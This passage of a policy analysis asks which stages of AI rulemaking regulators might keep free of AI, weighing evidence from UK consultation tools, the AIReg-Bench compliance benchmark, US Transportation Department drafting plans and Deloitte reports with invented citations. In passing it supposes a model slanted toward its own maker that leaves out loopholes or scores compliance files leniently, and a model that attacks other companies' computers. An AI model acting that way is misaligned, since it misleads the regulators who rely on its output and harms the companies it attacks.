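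| Share of the tool's themes that people also had or kept | 50% | 91% |
| F1 score for labelling | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The evaluators acknowledge the risk of anchoring, where people stay close to the first answer they see. Part of the gap has other causes, since the two comparisons mostly used different questions and the tool had improved before some of the live ones. But one consultation appears in both. When people worked separately on three of its questions, about 60% of the tool's themes matched theirs. When staff reviewed the tool's list for 19 questions, they kept 89% of its themes, even though the evaluators counted a changed title as a rejection. Staff may have recognised good themes that they would not have thought of themselves, or they may have accepted anything that looked reasonable, and an agency that only has staff review the tool's list can't tell which.

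The evaluators also tested whether the tool was less accurate for some demographic groups and found no evidence of systematic differences. This tests for slant based on who wrote a response rather than what the response argued. For the invented rule, an agency could use the same method to compare letters from developers with letters from their critics. It would need to, because an average F1 score can hide a difference between the two groups. A tool that scored 0.97 on developers' letters and 0.89 on an equal number of critics' letters would also average 0.93. The tool ran on Google's Gemini models, and Google would probably have to obey the invented rule.

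The evaluation also has a gap on rare arguments. The tool searches for "golden insights", the evaluation's term for points that only a few people make but that matter for policy. Staff reviewed 749 of these in the live consultations, and the tool had found 90% of those on the final list. But the blind comparison covered only main themes, so nobody who had worked independently of the tool checked whether it would find the one letter with a decisive argument about the 72-hour deadline.

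On the questions where a comparison was possible, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. An evaluation of Consult by the Incubator for AI (2025) found much the same for that tool. These results are good evidence of competence. But if two careful analysts often label a letter differently, a reviewer who disagrees with a tool can't be sure that the tool is wrong, which makes a small slant harder to notice.

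### Scoring safety files under the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* is still the best evidence on compliance evaluation. Three people with legal training scored each of its 120 documents from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ten models' scores with the median human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.863, and differed from the median by more than one point on only seven documents.

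The experts agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.651 on a related scale, a figure the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. One document about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Two of the six experts had strong leanings in opposite directions, and the figure rises to 0.786 without them. The results do not show that Gemini outperformed the lawyers, because the middle of three scores is steadier than any one person's, and the figures for Gemini and the lawyers come from different formulas.

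Averages again don't show the direction of mistakes. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the documents higher than the experts did and 1.7% lower. On average, its scores were 0.74 points too high, while those of OpenAI's larger o3 were 0.19 points too low. GPT-5 was almost neutral. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but also less accurate on every other measure, so an inspector can't assume that telling a lenient model to be strict will fix it.

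A slant as strong as o3 mini's would usually be clear if experts separately scored about 15 of the same files. That is a small number for a benchmark but not for a regulator of frontier AI, since the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024. A slant of GPT-5's size (0.07 points) would not show up in so few files, though it would also change few results.

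Another model wrote the documents in AIReg-Bench, which were short excerpts about fictional systems, mostly for uses such as hiring and exam monitoring. A real safety file for an advanced model would be longer, and its author might be trying to hide something. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a later contest, funded by the company regenold, for AI assistants that answer questions about the Act. These answers are easier to check than compliance scores because the reviewer can look them up in the law.

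### Reviewers who start to agree with the model

This assumes that reviewers judge the AI's output by their own standards. If the output changes those standards, a slanted text can look balanced to them.

The evidence on automation bias among officials is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people were more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's when other information contradicted it. The Dutch civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a government algorithm, which may have made them wary. The British figures, in which staff kept nine in ten of a tool's themes, suggest that officials do defer to such tools in ordinary work, though perhaps no more than they would to a colleague's list.

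Writing with a model can change what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants' posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards the assistant's view. An official who drafts a problem statement with a slanted assistant may therefore come to share its view and approve the text sincerely. However, writing a single post differs greatly from working on a rule for months, with colleagues, evidence and prior opinions to draw on.

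*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Those systems had been told to persuade people, unlike a model that summarises comments. The finding matters more when a reviewer questions a model's output and asks for an explanation. Users of the British consultation tool liked the reasons it gave for each step. Such reasons can help a reviewer find a mistake, but a sufficiently persuasive model can also make a wrong answer sound convincing.

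Reviewers can protect themselves by writing down their own view before reading the model's. This gives them an independent second version, but they have to do some of the work twice. This is also roughly the difference between the blind comparison and the non-blind one.

### The six stages compared

The table applies the four conditions to the invented rule. The ratings in the last two columns are judgements about what ordinary review would find, not what a determined investigator could find.

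| Stage | Outside fact | Repetition | Independent second version | Party likely to object | Error noticed | Slant noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | For cited facts only | None | Rare | Few, and late | Medium | Very low |
| Option generation | For each option, not for gaps | Very little | Rare but cheap | Commenters, often too late | Medium | Low |
| Impact assessment | For prices, not for forecasts | Some | Rival estimates | Industry, over costs | Medium | Low |
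| Legal drafting | Statutes and precedents | Little | Rare | Developers' lawyers | High | Medium |
| Consultation summaries | The comments themselves | A great deal | Possible on a sample | Organised commenters | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation of compliance | For deadlines and repeatable tests | Some | Possible on a sample | Developers that fail | Medium | Low |

Anyone can check the figures and references in a problem statement on untested models. Slant is harder to notice because it would lie in the choice of harms, and readers don't see the harms that were left out. People whose concerns are missing usually learn this from the published proposal, and by then their complaint will look like a demand for a different rule rather than an attempt to correct a mistake.

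Options have the same weakness in a milder form. A missing option leaves no trace in the options paper, but someone else can easily write their own short list, which would make the gap obvious. Few agencies do this routinely. Commenters sometimes supply the missing option, though often too late.

Officials can check the price of a safety test in an impact assessment against a laboratory's quotation, but they can't check the yearly chance of a serious accident, and an accident that showed the estimate was wrong would come too late. Developers often have their own figures, which help reveal errors, but they will challenge a cost that is too low and keep quiet about one that is too high. The White House office and the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board don't share that interest, but they mostly see the agency's own assumptions and may not produce independent estimates.

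Legal text gets the closest reading. If a drafter's model wrongly exempts hospitals or cites a repealed statute, some lawyer will probably notice during the comment period. Slant is more likely to survive when it takes the form of an omission that suits developers. A company whose largest training run falls just below the threshold has good reason not to mention that the word "cumulative" is missing. Academics and campaigners might mention it if they understand how developers count training runs, so the rating for slant depends on whether the rule has well-informed critics.

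Consultation summaries are the only stage with enough repetition for the sampling tests above. Staff on the British tool took one to five hours to review 100 responses, so 1,100 checks would take 11 to 55 hours. An agency could spare that much time for an important rule, but ordinary review doesn't include these checks, and the British evaluators treat a formal check of the labels as optional. Large organisations will look for their own arguments in the agency's reply and complain if they are missing. Someone who wrote a single letter may never read the reply, and a sample will almost certainly miss that letter.

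An agency can check a compliance evaluation by rerunning a test or having people rescore some of the files, but only developers that fail will appeal. Outsiders could catch the faults in South Africa and at ENISA because the documents were public. AIReg-Bench found that companies publish almost none of the technical files they prepare under the EU AI Act. If a lenient model passes an unsafe system, the error may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

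## What is lost by doing each stage without AI

An agency that keeps AI out of a stage uses more staff time, takes longer, and sometimes produces worse or less complete work. The best figures are for consultation summaries, though most of them come from the governments that built the tools. There is much less evidence on the other stages, so any comparison of what is lost at each has to rely on estimates.

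### Consult in Scotland and in the water review

The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the UK government, built Consult to do the slow part of analysing a consultation. Like the Department for Transport's tool, it draws up a list of themes and then labels each answer by theme. Its first live test came in early 2025, when the Scottish Government asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and received about 2,000 responses to six open questions. Scottish officials revised the list of themes, and six reviewers then checked the labels on each answer.

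The Incubator for AI reports an average F1 score of 0.76 for Consult, and reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged on 60% of the answers. They saw those labels before deciding, so the score probably overstates the tool's performance. Their corrections hardly changed the ranking of themes by frequency, which the Incubator treats as the main influence on policy. That ranking matters less in American rulemaking, where a single unusual argument can be decisive, and Consult was weaker at spotting such arguments. It used the label "Other", meaning a reason missing from its list of themes, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Reviewers said afterwards that the tool's original list, which it had then condensed, already covered most of these cases.

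Consult's second big test was the Independent Water Commission's review of water regulation in England and Wales. It sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Two groups of people also labelled responses. Consult's labels matched each group's labels (F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82) more closely than the two groups' labels matched each other (0.74).

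According to the same announcement, Consult matched one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the groups because the tool could match either one. A tool that matched each group 59% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.41² ≈ 0.83). The tool is still slightly ahead on F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison.

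Reading the 50,000 responses was also easier than the figure suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage and only 1,769 came directly. One campaign's 970 responses all followed the same template. The Commission's policy experts still read the most technical material, the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, one by one.

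### What the savings claims leave out

The government department responsible for Consult says the tool could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million in staff costs. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* spreads this over 500 consultations a year, or 150 days and £40,000 for each. But the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes the £20 million as the estimated amount spent on the whole process, which the tool could "significantly reduce", so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the savings than a forecast.

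Later claims are vaguer. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* says Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments and saved "tens of thousands of admin hours and millions of pounds". If the total were 20,000 hours, the average saving would be about 75 working days per consultation, and 40,000 hours would match the 150 days in the headline claim. The Incubator is not currently taking on new consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027.

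How much time the tool saves depends mostly on how much of its work people check. In an early test, two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers by hand. *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record on the tool, reports that the sample took people six hours and the tool three minutes. The advisers therefore spent 36 seconds on each answer if they took six hours each, or 18 seconds if six hours was their combined time. In the Scottish trial, people took a median of 23 seconds to check the tool's labels on an answer. The two consultations differed, and longer answers take longer both to label and to check, but checking every label seems to take roughly as long as labelling from scratch.

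This is the situation in which Ascher would advise an agency not to use a model. The government plans to solve this by using Consult on major consultations without having officials review each response. At 23 seconds an answer, the 22 hours of checking in the water review would cover about 3,400 answers. Most of the saving therefore comes from labels that nobody checks.

Consult also needed human work before the labelling began. The Scottish officials merged, split and reworded themes over several rounds, and found the last round as hard as the first. The Incubator concluded that this way of approving themes would not scale. People who build a list of themes without AI do similar work, though usually from a sample of responses.

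Britain's Department for Transport estimates that its own tool cuts the total cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%, according to Highways Magazine, with survey design, human review and report writing making up most of the rest. By that estimate, an agency without the tool would pay two to three times as much.

### What people think of it

Excluding AI might still be worth the money if the public trusted the result more. Nesta, a British research foundation, worked with the Incubator to find out what people thought of Consult. In 18 discussion sessions, 144 members of the public learned how the tool worked and debated its benefits and risks before voting. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that 60% felt positive about the use of Consult and 18% felt negative, but only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk and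 34% were not.

The existing process also left more participants dissatisfied (about 43%) than satisfied (27%), so an agency can't assume that people will trust a summary more because officials wrote it.

Participants' reservations are directly relevant to rules about AI. More than three quarters still worried that somebody could manipulate the model, even after hearing what the Incubator planned to do about it. Many groups disliked the government's reliance on an American company's model (Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time), and some people wondered whether the model was politically biased. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight, and participants wanted people to check more of the responses when the subject was sensitive. A consultation on how strictly to regulate OpenAI, analysed by an OpenAI model, would surely count as sensitive. Participants were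 not considering that case, so support for using Consult in it might well be lower.

### Sixteen minutes, plus three weeks

On a smaller scale, the planning service for Cambridge and the surrounding district worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, a tool that groups and summarises comments on local plans. In its first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations on supplementary guidance in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team.

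The ratio is impressive, but 18.5 hours is about two and a half days' work. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that when five more authorities tried PlanAI, some needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. The ministry still puts the average efficiency gain at around 90% for the part of the process that the tool performs. An authority with only a few hundred short comments could spend more time on preparation than it saves on reading.

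Greater Cambridge used a mixed system in which people could opt out of AI summaries. About 5% of respondents to its latest plan did so, and officers analysed their comments by hand. Greater Cambridge also used a tool that summarises each comment and lets the person correct the summary before submission. Commenters are more likely than anyone else to notice if the summary omits one of their points. An agency could ask people to write their own summaries instead, but many would not bother, so excluding AI would lower quality somewhat as well as take more time.

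### A rule from Gemini in 20 minutes

Of all the stages, drafting has attracted the boldest claims for AI, with the least evidence to support them. In December 2025, more than 100 staff at the US Transportation Department watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini. The presenter typed in keywords on a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use Gemini to write rules the following month, based on departmental records and interviews with six employees. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. Gregory Zerzan, the general counsel, told a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

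One employee noticed that the demonstration document appeared to lack the binding part of a rule, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, so it offered little evidence of how well Gemini drafts law. Another said the presenter called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Preambles are a poor place to save effort because courts examine them.

Staff objected that a rule writer must know the subject and the existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. However, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. These losses make it harder to do without AI, but they also leave fewer experienced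 people to check a draft.

The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. Much of the debate since then has been about the courts. In July, Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026).

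*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a cruder use of AI, in which two officials gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional and rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from the chatbot's output. The case involved grants rather than a rule, and the test the officials applied would have been unlawful even without a chatbot. But the recorded prompts and answers made the officials' motives unusually easy to prove, and an agency that drafts rules with AI creates similar records.

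An agency can weigh this risk against the time saved. Suppose AI drafting saves three months but raises the chance that a court strikes down the rule from 10% to 25%, and a replacement takes two years. The added risk causes an average delay of 0.15 × 24 = 3.6 months, which is more than the time saved. With these figures, AI drafting saves time overall only if it raises the risk by less than 12.5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real increase. Careful review would reduce it but use up some of the three months saved.

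### How much of the timetable is writing

A drafting tool can save at most the time that drafting takes. The revision of the fine particle standard that Caputo describes took three years. If writing had taken six months of that and AI had done 85% of it, the rule would have arrived about five months sooner, a saving of 14%. If writing had taken half of the three years, the saving would have been about 15 months. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the time goes to writing, which the Transportation Department's claims do not address.

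Several other steps take the same time no matter how the agency writes the text. Zerzan's 30 days end when the draft is ready for White House review, before the review itself, the comment period and the replies to comments. In South Africa, Cabinet is not due to see the redrafted AI policy until at least three months after the drafting team's deadline.

Resolving disagreement can take longer than any of these steps. The US federal judiciary has been trying to write its own AI rules. According to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026), the project is stuck on how to define AI and on the burdens it would place on litigators, and officials are moving towards shelving it. A chatbot could suggest definitions quickly, but the lawyers and judges would still have to agree on one.

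Drafting without AI is slower, but the greater loss may be that no model checks the human-written draft for loopholes. Staff could ask a model to invent hundreds of training runs and look for any that escape the 10^26 threshold, which might reveal that the draft is missing the word "cumulative". A lawyer can confirm each suggested loophole in a few minutes, so this use easily passes Ascher's test. A model biased towards its maker might omit some loopholes, but the agency would be no worse off than if it had never asked, provided that staff kept looking themselves.

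### Forecasts and combinations

An impact assessment without AI can still use spreadsheets and ordinary statistical software. In the earlier example, testing cost $40 million a year and halved the chance of a $10 billion accident. An analyst can work out with simple arithmetic that the rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of an accident exceeds 0.8%. AI would not supply the missing data on whether the actual chance is above or below that.

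AI is more useful for covering a large literature. Suppose 300 studies might bear on the costs and risks of the invented rule. Reading each for half an hour would take an analyst 150 hours. If a model picks out the 60 most relevant, the reading takes 30 hours, which saves about 17 working days. The analyst won't know whether the other 240 included an important study, though a colleague could read a few to check.

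AI can also compare more combinations of measures than people can. A person who spent one minute on each of the two billion combinations in the simulation by Barnett and colleagues would need about 4,000 years. Officials don't need to rank them all, but without AI they lose the chance that a search would find a good package nobody had thought of. That loss is hard to value because the simulation measured lay readers' reactions rather than real effects. There is still no good evidence that AI makes the cost-benefit analysis of a real rule more accurate.

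### Safety files and transcripts

The time it takes to evaluate compliance by hand depends on what the inspectors read. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year and submit a 300-page safety file for each. At three minutes a page, one file takes 15 hours and all 20 take 300 hours. A small office can manage that without AI, and having a second person read every file would add only 300 hours.

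Without AI, inspectors would struggle to read all the evidence behind the files. A developer might test one model with a million prompts and keep every answer. At two minutes an answer, a person would need about 33,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, to read them all. Reading a sample helps find common failures, but if only one answer in 10,000 gives real help with a weapon, an inspector has to read about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding one. That takes 1,000 hours for each model and 20,000 hours for all 20, or a year of full-time work for a dozen people. They would probably also become less attentive after the first few thousand answers.

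Ordinary software can narrow the search by looking for keywords, but dangerous answers need not contain obvious ones. AI can read every answer and pass the suspicious ones to an inspector, who can confirm each quickly. To find what the model failed to flag, the inspector would have to sample the remaining answers, which brings back the sampling problem. Still, an AI reader that may miss things should be compared with having no reader at all, and by that standard excluding AI greatly reduces coverage.

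Developers will increasingly use AI to monitor their systems, gather evidence and fill in compliance reports, which could make strict rules less burdensome. If AI did 90% of the work on the reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, the estimated burden would fall from 5,000 hours a year to 500, and the government could ask for much more information before the burden returned to its original level. An agency that keeps AI out of its own evaluation still gets this benefit, because the automation happens inside the companies, but it can't use all the information. Companies could send monitoring data every day, but inspectors reading it without AI might get through it only once a quarter, so an incident could go unnoticed for most of that time.

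AI also lets a developer overwhelm an inspector with paperwork, because a 3,000-page safety file becomes as cheap to produce as a 300-page one. At the longer length, reading all 20 files takes 3,000 hours instead of 300. The agency can respond with page limits and a fixed format, but a page limit also gives a developer an excuse for leaving things out.

### The hours in framing and options

No government seems to have published figures on AI savings in problem framing or option generation, but they can be roughly estimated because few people do this work and they do it once for each rule. Suppose three officials spend four weeks on the problem statement, 60 working days in all, and AI would have saved a third of that. Excluding AI then adds 20 days of work, which costs roughly £5,300 at the £267 or so per day that the UK figures imply. If generating options takes half as much work, excluding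 AI there adds another ten days and £2,700. Even if these guesses are three times too low, the total is less than the £40,000 average cost of analysing a single consultation.

The loss of ideas is harder to estimate. Suppose there are ten serious options, the staff would think of eight, and a model would suggest one of the other two. Excluding the model loses one option, which matters only if it was better than the eight. Agencies have other ways to find it, such as calling a few academics or publishing an early notice that asks for alternatives. These take time too, but they bring in people with knowledge that both the staff and the model lack.

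The Scottish trial provides some indirect evidence that people miss things a tool would catch. Reviewers wished they had trusted the tool's long list of themes more, because they had spent so much effort on small changes to it. Officials also said that starting from the responses, rather than their own expectations, reduced bias. But the tool had 2,000 responses to work from. A problem statement may have no such material behind it, and the expectations would then come from the model.

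### The case for excluding nothing

The figures so far treat human work as the standard, but human work is flawed too. In the early labelling test, people made procedural mistakes on 29 of 1,200 answers (about 2.4%), such as skipping part of an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. The two advisers chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time. An official who has spent years arguing for lighter regulation will also read letters with that view in mind. An agency that excludes AI keeps these problems and loses a second reading that would contain different mistakes.

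The argument is strong for error but weaker for slant, because an agency can assign officials with different opinions to the same task, which it can't do with copies of one model. The same labelling test also doesn't show that the tool was better overall. A senior adviser decided which themes were correct, and the tool matched the adviser's choices 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two people.

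A second argument is that officials who do all their work without AI will be slower than the companies they regulate. Developers will use their best models to study a draft rule, write comments, find loopholes and prepare for inspections, and the gap will grow with each new model. Officials may also understand AI less well if they never use it. In an emergency, such as a model that starts attacking other companies' computers, an agency with no AI tools or experience using them might take weeks to do what a developer's lawyers do in a day.

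This adoption gap is a good reason not to ban AI from an agency, but a weaker reason not to reserve one or two stages for people. Staff who write the problem statement without AI can still use models for research on other rules, test them in a laboratory and learn how they fail. The gap matters most where officials and companies compete directly over the same material, as they do when searching for loopholes and examining test results. Nobody competes with officials to write a problem statement faster. An agency could also allow AI in a reserved stage during an emergency, if it had decided in advance what counts as one.

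The third argument is that slow rules go out of date. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year. If officials choose a threshold of 10^26 operations at the start of a three-year rulemaking, then by the end a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of that, well below the threshold. Delay is harmful here, but even if AI drafting shortened the process by the five months estimated earlier, the developer would need a sixth of the computing power instead of an eighth, and the rule would still not cover the model. The agency would do better to write a threshold that falls automatically each year, or to give itself the power to change the number quickly.

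Delay can also prevent a rule from being finished. If the Bureau had moved a few months faster, it might have finished its reporting rule before President Trump rescinded the order behind it, although his administration could still have removed the finished rule, more slowly.

### Two hundred letters and fifty thousand

Most of these losses depend on how much material there is. At 36 seconds an answer, officials could label six answers from each of 200 respondents in 12 hours. With 50,000 respondents, the same work would take 3,000 hours, or about two years for one person. An agency with 60 days to reply would need about ten full-time readers, and few agencies have that many to spare.

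AI starts to save time somewhere between these extremes. Suppose preparing the data takes one official two and a half weeks, or about 90 hours, as it might have done for some of the PlanAI authorities. If staff then check a random 5% of the labels, the tool saves about 35 seconds an answer and makes up the preparation time after roughly 9,300 answers, or 1,550 respondents. If they check every label, at 23 seconds each, it saves only 13 seconds an answer and takes about 4,150 respondents to break even. If people can label an answer in 18 seconds, the lower estimate from the early test, checking every label never saves time. These figures come from short answers to different consultations, so they allow only rough comparisons. Long legal submissions would take far longer to read, so the break-even point would come sooner.

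The table gives the estimated cost of reserving each stage for the invented rule.

| Stage | Extra staff time | Quality and coverage lost | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | About 20 days | Some less-known research | Low |
| Option generation | About 10 days | Perhaps one serious option | Low |
| Impact assessment | About 17 days of reading | Studies and combinations nobody has time for | Medium |
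| Legal drafting | Up to several months | Loopholes that a model might have found | Medium |
| Consultation summaries | About 2 days for 200 respondents, 430 for 50,000 | Consistency between readers | Low for small consultations, very high for large ones |
| Evaluation of compliance | Little for safety files, a dozen full-time staff for test transcripts | Rare failures in the transcripts | Medium to high |

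A large number of responses doesn't necessarily mean that AI is needed for all of them. In the water review, 96% of responses came through campaigns, and software without AI can group identical letters. If each of the 1,769 direct responses took 15 minutes to read, four people could have finished them in about three weeks. Campaign letters are harder to process when people add their own paragraphs, and AI may make such variation more common by wording each letter differently.

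Agencies can also partly control how much they have to read. The water review asked 73 questions, and each open question adds another answer to read from everyone who replies. An agency that wanted people to read every response about the 72-hour deadline could ask only three questions and request that long submissions put the main argument on the first page.

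## Whether one stage can be reserved while others use AI

Reserving problem framing would place little burden on an agency, but officials who frame a problem without AI must first read documents that AI may have helped produce. For the invented rule, these might include a briefing from colleagues, a consultant's report, academic research, and letters from the public responding to an early notice.

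### Briefings and consultants' reports

*Research and information gathering*, the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for Australian public servants, gives the example of Alex, who may upload a difficult report to a public AI tool, ask for help with the summary and key themes, and check the result with experts. Telling readers about the AI is optional, so an official who receives the summary may not know that a tool helped choose the themes. In its *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), the agency promises every public servant access to generative AI. If a government gives all its staff this access, a ban that covers only the framing team won't cover most of the people who write its briefings.

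Consultants can also bring AI into work that an agency commissions. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations, including whether the system's code matched the law. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, alerted the press. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports.

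Deloitte's explanation is in the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025). The employment department had agreed that the firm could use ChatGPT to analyse code, on a system the department hosted. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations, which the firm called "publishing related tasks". The staff had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and their review corrected some errors but missed others. The false citations therefore came from work that looked clerical, not from the code analysis that the department had assessed.

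In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for its health workforce. At least four of the plan's citations were to papers that don't exist or that nobody could find, according to The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. One of these citations supported a claim that paying staff to stay saves money in the longer term. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of that paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Deloitte stands by its recommendations and says it used AI only to support a small number of citations, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

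A similar claim could easily end up in the problem statement for the invented rule. Suppose a consultant writes that developers already test their models thoroughly and cites a study that doesn't exist. An official who relies on the consultant's report without looking up the study will define the problem as late reporting and leave out testing.

AI can also affect a text after its authors have finished. The same province's ten-year education plan contained invented references, and its two authors said the errors were probably introduced inside government after they submitted their draft. The education department later called the AI-generated references "unacceptable". The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* took this as apparent confirmation that AI had been used. An agency that reserves a stage should therefore compare the text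 its staff hand over with the text it publishes, which ordinary software can do in seconds.

### What the new contracts can control

Both governments changed their contract terms. Australian agencies that use the government's standard forms for consultants now either consent to the use of AI or refuse it, according to an email from the Department of Finance. If an agency consents, the consultant may use only agency-approved systems, must check the output, and must keep detailed records. Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte had no terms on AI. The province now makes bidders declare any intended use of AI, which it may refuse, change, or later audit.

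An Australian agency that reserves a stage can apply the restriction to its suppliers by refusing consent for them to use AI. For example, an agency that reserved problem framing could refuse consent for every report it commissioned for that purpose and still allow AI in other contracts. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) tells agencies to consider that excluding AI could increase delivery time and project costs.

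Such a ban is hard to enforce. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* points out that clients can hardly tell whether an individual consultant is using a language model. An audit may find invented citations, but a consultant who asks a chatbot which harms to cover and then writes the report by hand leaves little trace in the text. The duty to check output also adds less than it seems to, because Deloitte's staff in Australia already had that duty under the firm's policies.

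### Research that AI has processed

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence in public comments to US agencies on AI policy. Officials framing a rule about AI would have good reason to read it. The researchers started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing mass-campaign letters and comments shorter than two pages, among others. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The researchers conclude that comments alone are probably not how industry overwhelms regulators with information.

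Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the citations. Compared with human annotations, it found about 90% of the sentences with citations, but about 18% of the sentences it returned were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then sorted 2,714 sources that simpler software could not classify. The researchers kept only the half of its classifications with a high confidence rating and coded the rest by hand. They checked 623 classifications and found 620 correct.

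The main result is too large for plausible extraction errors to explain. If Gemini had found 95% of universities' citations but only 80% of businesses', a measured ratio of 2.4 would mean a true ratio of about 2.0, which still puts universities far ahead. But the same error could make a true ratio of 1.0 appear as 1.2, so an official should trust the small differences less. Tran and colleagues describe their use of AI in enough detail for a reader to work this out, but a briefing that reduced the study to one sentence would probably omit those details.

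The study also shows that people could read many of these comments themselves. The 40 dockets averaged about 67 comments long enough to include, which would take about 17 hours to read at 15 minutes each. The excluded short comments averaged about 260 per docket and would add between four and five hours at a minute each. An official could therefore read everything in a docket of average size in about three days, though some dockets are much larger.

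### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

There seems to be no well-documented case of AI-written mass comments changing a rule. The closest is from Southern California, where the regional air quality agency proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency received more than 20,000 emails against the plan, and its board rejected it seven to five in June 2025. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns.

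Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about their letters. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of letters sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The board was also under pressure from nearly 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue.

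People who read the raw emails noticed that several came from the same CiviClick address under different names, and that one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. A tool that sorted the emails by theme would have reported thousands of objections about cost and omitted these clues.

AI makes such campaigns harder to filter. Tran and colleagues treated two letters as near-duplicates when their text was more than 90% similar. This test caught an artist and a small business owner making the same complaint in almost the same words. A language model could reword every letter so that no two were that similar. Even where officials are not allowed to decide by the number of letters on each side, 20,000 reworded letters could keep them from finding the one letter with a new argument about the 72-hour deadline.

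### A fourth consideration: input control

Reserving a stage is worthwhile only to the extent that its inputs can be kept free of AI or read first-hand. This criterion, input control, belongs alongside bearing, detectability and the cost of exclusion because it limits how much an agency will benefit from reserving a stage.

Suppose slanted AI input would do 6 units of harm in problem framing, and two thirds of that harm would come through briefings and reports. Banning AI in the framing team alone would then prevent 2 units. The team could prevent some of the other 4 by reading incident reports and studies instead of summaries.

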